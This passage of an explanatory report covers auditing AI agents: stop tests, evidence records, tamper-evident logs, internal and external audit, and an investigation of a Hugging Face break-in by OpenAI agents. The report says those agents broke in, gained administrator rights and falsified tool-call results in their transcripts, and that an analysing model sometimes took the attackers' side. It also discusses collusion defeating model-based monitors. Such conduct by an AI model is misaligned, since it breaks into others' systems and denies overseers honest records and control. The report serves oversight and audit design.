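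To test the stop, the auditor chooses the time and selects agents from the bank's list, not from the registry. Test accounts send small payments continuously while the duty manager gives the order to stop. The auditor times the stop by the last payment the bank accepted, not by the dashboard. The auditor then tries the agents' credentials on other routes, such as file imports, and tries to restart an agent with only one approval. One senior manager should know about the test in advance, because it interrupts real work.

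A finding should give the claim that failed, the evidence, the cause, an owner and a deadline. One might read, "File imports bypass the decision point. They carried 800 payments in six months. The finance systems manager will route them through it by 31 March." Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. They also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds. A conclusion about payments might lapse when the company adds a payment route or replaces the agents' model. After the 31 March deadline, the auditor should repeat the original test instead of accepting a note that the problem is fixed.

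### What an evidence record must hold

An ordinary log entry for the fraudulent payment might read "payment sent, 18,400 euros, 09:14". It leaves out who authorised the payment, which rules applied and whether anyone considered stopping it. Tallam attributes this to the purpose of logs, which programmers write to find faults in their own software, recording whatever they expect to need. An evidence record has the same required parts for every decision. If the layer had held the payment, the record might look like this:

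| Part | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chain | Whose authority the agent used | Accounts employee, then invoice agent, with the permissions of each |
| Decision | What the layer decided | Hold the payment and ask the head of accounts payable |
| Rules applied | Why it decided that | The clause on recently changed bank details |
| Enforcement results | Whether the decision took effect | No payment credential issued, connection closed |
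| Links | Which other records belong to the task | The earlier change to the supplier's account |
| Seal | Whether anyone has altered the record | A digital signature |

This list omits the state of the session, even though Tallam's decisions depend on it. An auditor who replayed this decision without the session history would see an ordinary payment to a registered supplier. The links lead to the earlier steps only if the records of those steps survive. The record should therefore include a snapshot of the relevant history.

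Gong and colleagues define a longer record of 13 fields, which includes snapshots of the agent's registry entry and its mandate but has no field for the history of the session. Their prototype filled every field in all 48 test cases, and every decision could be replayed. When the checks ran inside the agent's own software, the records held only 7 of the 13 fields and none of the decisions could be replayed. The researchers point out that a filled field can still contain false information.

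Auditors also separate evidence gathered before an action from evidence gathered after it. If the system pays a printer, for example, the record needs both the approval, which proves that the payment was authorized, and the bank receipt, which proves that money moved. It also needs to include any mismatch in the accounts. The model's own explanation helps diagnose a fault, but it does not establish why the layer allowed the action.

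*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers to log more of the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. In the invoice case, this could show that the new account number came from an email. When several companies are involved, the document makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the trail coherent. For the online retailer, that would be the agent platform. A retailer that uses three platforms would have to join their three trails itself.

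Auditors often have to work with incomplete records. Tallam's links let an auditor tell whether a record is missing or nothing happened. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, a program used only some of the records to reconstruct what agents might have done, and it never ruled out an action that had taken place.

### Visible tampering and invisible omissions

A company can detect changes to its records by storing in each record a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a record's contents. If an administrator changes 18,400 euros to 1,840, the record no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Deleting or reordering records also causes a mismatch.

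An administrator who also holds the signing key could rebuild the whole chain after the change. To prevent this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The administrator could then rewrite only the records made since the last fingerprint was sent. Corrections go into new records that refer to the old ones. If privacy rules require the company to delete old contents, it can keep their fingerprints so that the rest of the chain can still be verified.

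Signatures and fingerprints cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that they also cannot rule out a violation if the audited party decides which entries to submit. Leaving out an entry changes neither the other entries nor their fingerprints, so a complete log and a selective one look the same to the auditor. In a test the paper cites, with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, a chained log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

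Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 cases in which the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had successfully falsified tool calls in their transcripts. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have created a file. The transcript showed a false result, and the file did not exist. A seal applied afterwards would have preserved the false entry. The agents' known falsifications were small experiments, but they show why an auditor should compare records with the systems that the actions were supposed to change.

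### Four choices for internal audit

Most of this work can fall to internal audit, which reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could set up such a function. One reason to do so is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance that their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets each company decide who does the work and how.

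**Level.** Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance:

| Level | What the auditor examines | How fast the assurance goes stale | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals and classifiers | Fast, as attacks and models change | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | At a medium rate | Medium |
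| Governance | Decision rights, escalation and board oversight | Slowly | Low |

The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. A control layer belongs mainly to the system level, and a company that rents its models can seldom audit the models themselves. Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid for a long time, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix known weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an audit of all three levels becomes outdated slowly, because one level can reveal deterioration in another. That may be true of the overall picture, but including a year-old model test in a combined report doesn't make the test any more current.

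**Sourcing.** In-house auditors know the company and can examine sensitive material safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also sells the company advice or software, but the company must share more confidential data with it. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. The balance can change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which went from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

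**Frequency.** Companies in many industries audit high-risk areas once a year. A major AI model appears about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits of a control layer. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks after an unexpected change, and continuous automated audits. For the payment layer, software could compare the bank's list with the layer's records every night. Auditors could replay decisions after each major change of model or rules, and examine governance once a year.

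**Access.** The available information limits what an auditor can conclude:

- Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends.
- Procedures and system documents show whether the controls could work.
- Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow the procedures.
- Logs, settings and test results show whether the software does what the documents describe.

An auditor who sees only policies should offer only limited assurance and explain why. Technical access is the most dangerous kind to give, since a leak could help an attacker. To limit this risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. This is less of a problem when auditing a control layer, because the auditor needs the layer's rules, settings and records but seldom a model's internal parameters.

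### What a certificate shows

A supplier may answer an auditor's questions with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The certificate shows that an outside body examined the supplier's management system and found that it met the standard. It does not show that every payment passes a decision point, that the records are complete or that a stop order works.

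The organisation also chooses the scope of certification. A platform company could hold a valid certificate that covers its chatbot business but not the agents it rents to retailers. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope statement, the list of controls the company included or excluded, and the date of the last audit. A SOC 2 report, which many software companies provide as evidence of their security, can be more informative. For a "Type 2" report, auditors test whether particular controls worked over a period of months. The buyer still has to check whether those controls include the ones that govern agents. Gomez and colleagues find that AI developers' certificates support specific technical claims, but they find little evidence that assurance extends to the whole company's governance.

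Standards made for agents are less mature. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. One proposes a common log format for agents, and the other proposes a format for receipts that cover approved, declined and executed actions. Both had gone through at least 11 revisions by November 2026, but such drafts have no official standing. A finished format would make records easier to read and compare, but a company could follow it exactly and still leave out its worst incidents.

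### Proposals for outside audits of AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes:

| Level | Typical length | Access and methods | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information | Feasible, with early pilots completed |
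| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, freedom to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Verification designed to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The two lower levels can find mistakes, but they are less likely to find deliberate deception. If a supplier advertises an outside audit, a company buying its agent should therefore ask how long the audit took, what the auditor could examine and how much depended on the supplier's own statements.

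To address the auditors' incentives, the proposal would also require them to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies cannot seek out a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor. The levels are still a design, and nobody has shown that audits at higher levels find more faults in practice.

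### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by Wijk and colleagues is a useful test of what outsiders can learn on a company's terms. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Shortly before the work began, METR had published its own list of what a full investigation needs, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. OpenAI provided only part of it:

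| What METR considers necessary | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering just over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |
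| Weeks or months | Six days, in three visits |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, mostly during one week in July. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's repairs would help.

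The investigators' best check was to sample messages at random from the board, as in the payment audit, and search the transcripts for the agents that had written them. During the second visit, this suggested that the roughly 285 transcripts they had at that point covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis with more messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely or certain author. With a sample of that size, the share of all messages traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The message board was also an imperfect reference, because agents had gained administrator rights over it before OpenAI copied it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered it much, but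 could not rule it out.

The investigators also acknowledged a weakness in their methods. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because these were so long, even though agents built on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's submission to Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

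Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators were free to describe the terms of their work, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

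Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that an investigation is not independent if the company can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some added that using a model to investigate models like it would fail in the case that matters most, when the models are colluding. Others wanted more evidence from before OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from that period.

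These objections do little to weaken the main findings about what the agents did that week, which rest on a large and well-tested set of records. They matter more for conclusions about OpenAI. The investigation did not examine the company's monitoring, stop procedures or repairs, so it provides no evidence that they now work. A company that wants a more independent inquiry should agree before an incident that investigators will choose the data, an outside party will rule on disputed redactions, and the company cannot end the work early.

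### Evidence that others can compare

Each investigation covers one incident at one company. Lu and Bengio argue that no single organisation or country can observe enough systems, failures and near misses to identify every emerging risk. They propose common evidence models, which are shared rules for what to record and in what form. Countries would collect evidence from AI systems in use, and trusted organisations would combine it internationally while protecting confidential information.

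If retailers reported their failures to a shared body, the combined reports could reveal a fraudster who obtains two false refunds from each of 500 retailers, as long as all of them recorded the agent's model, the customer's claim and the later discovery that the parcel had arrived. The retailers would not have to share customers' names, but they might still hesitate to report to a body that a regulator or competitor could question.

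Lu and Bengio leave the details to future research, including which evidence to collect and how to collect it cheaply and anonymize it. Shared definitions may be as hard to agree on as shared formats. One of the AI judges in Yang's tests missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals to a person counted as stops, and 9.8% if they did not. Two companies could each report a different one of these figures for the same check, and an outsider would conclude that one company was seven times safer.
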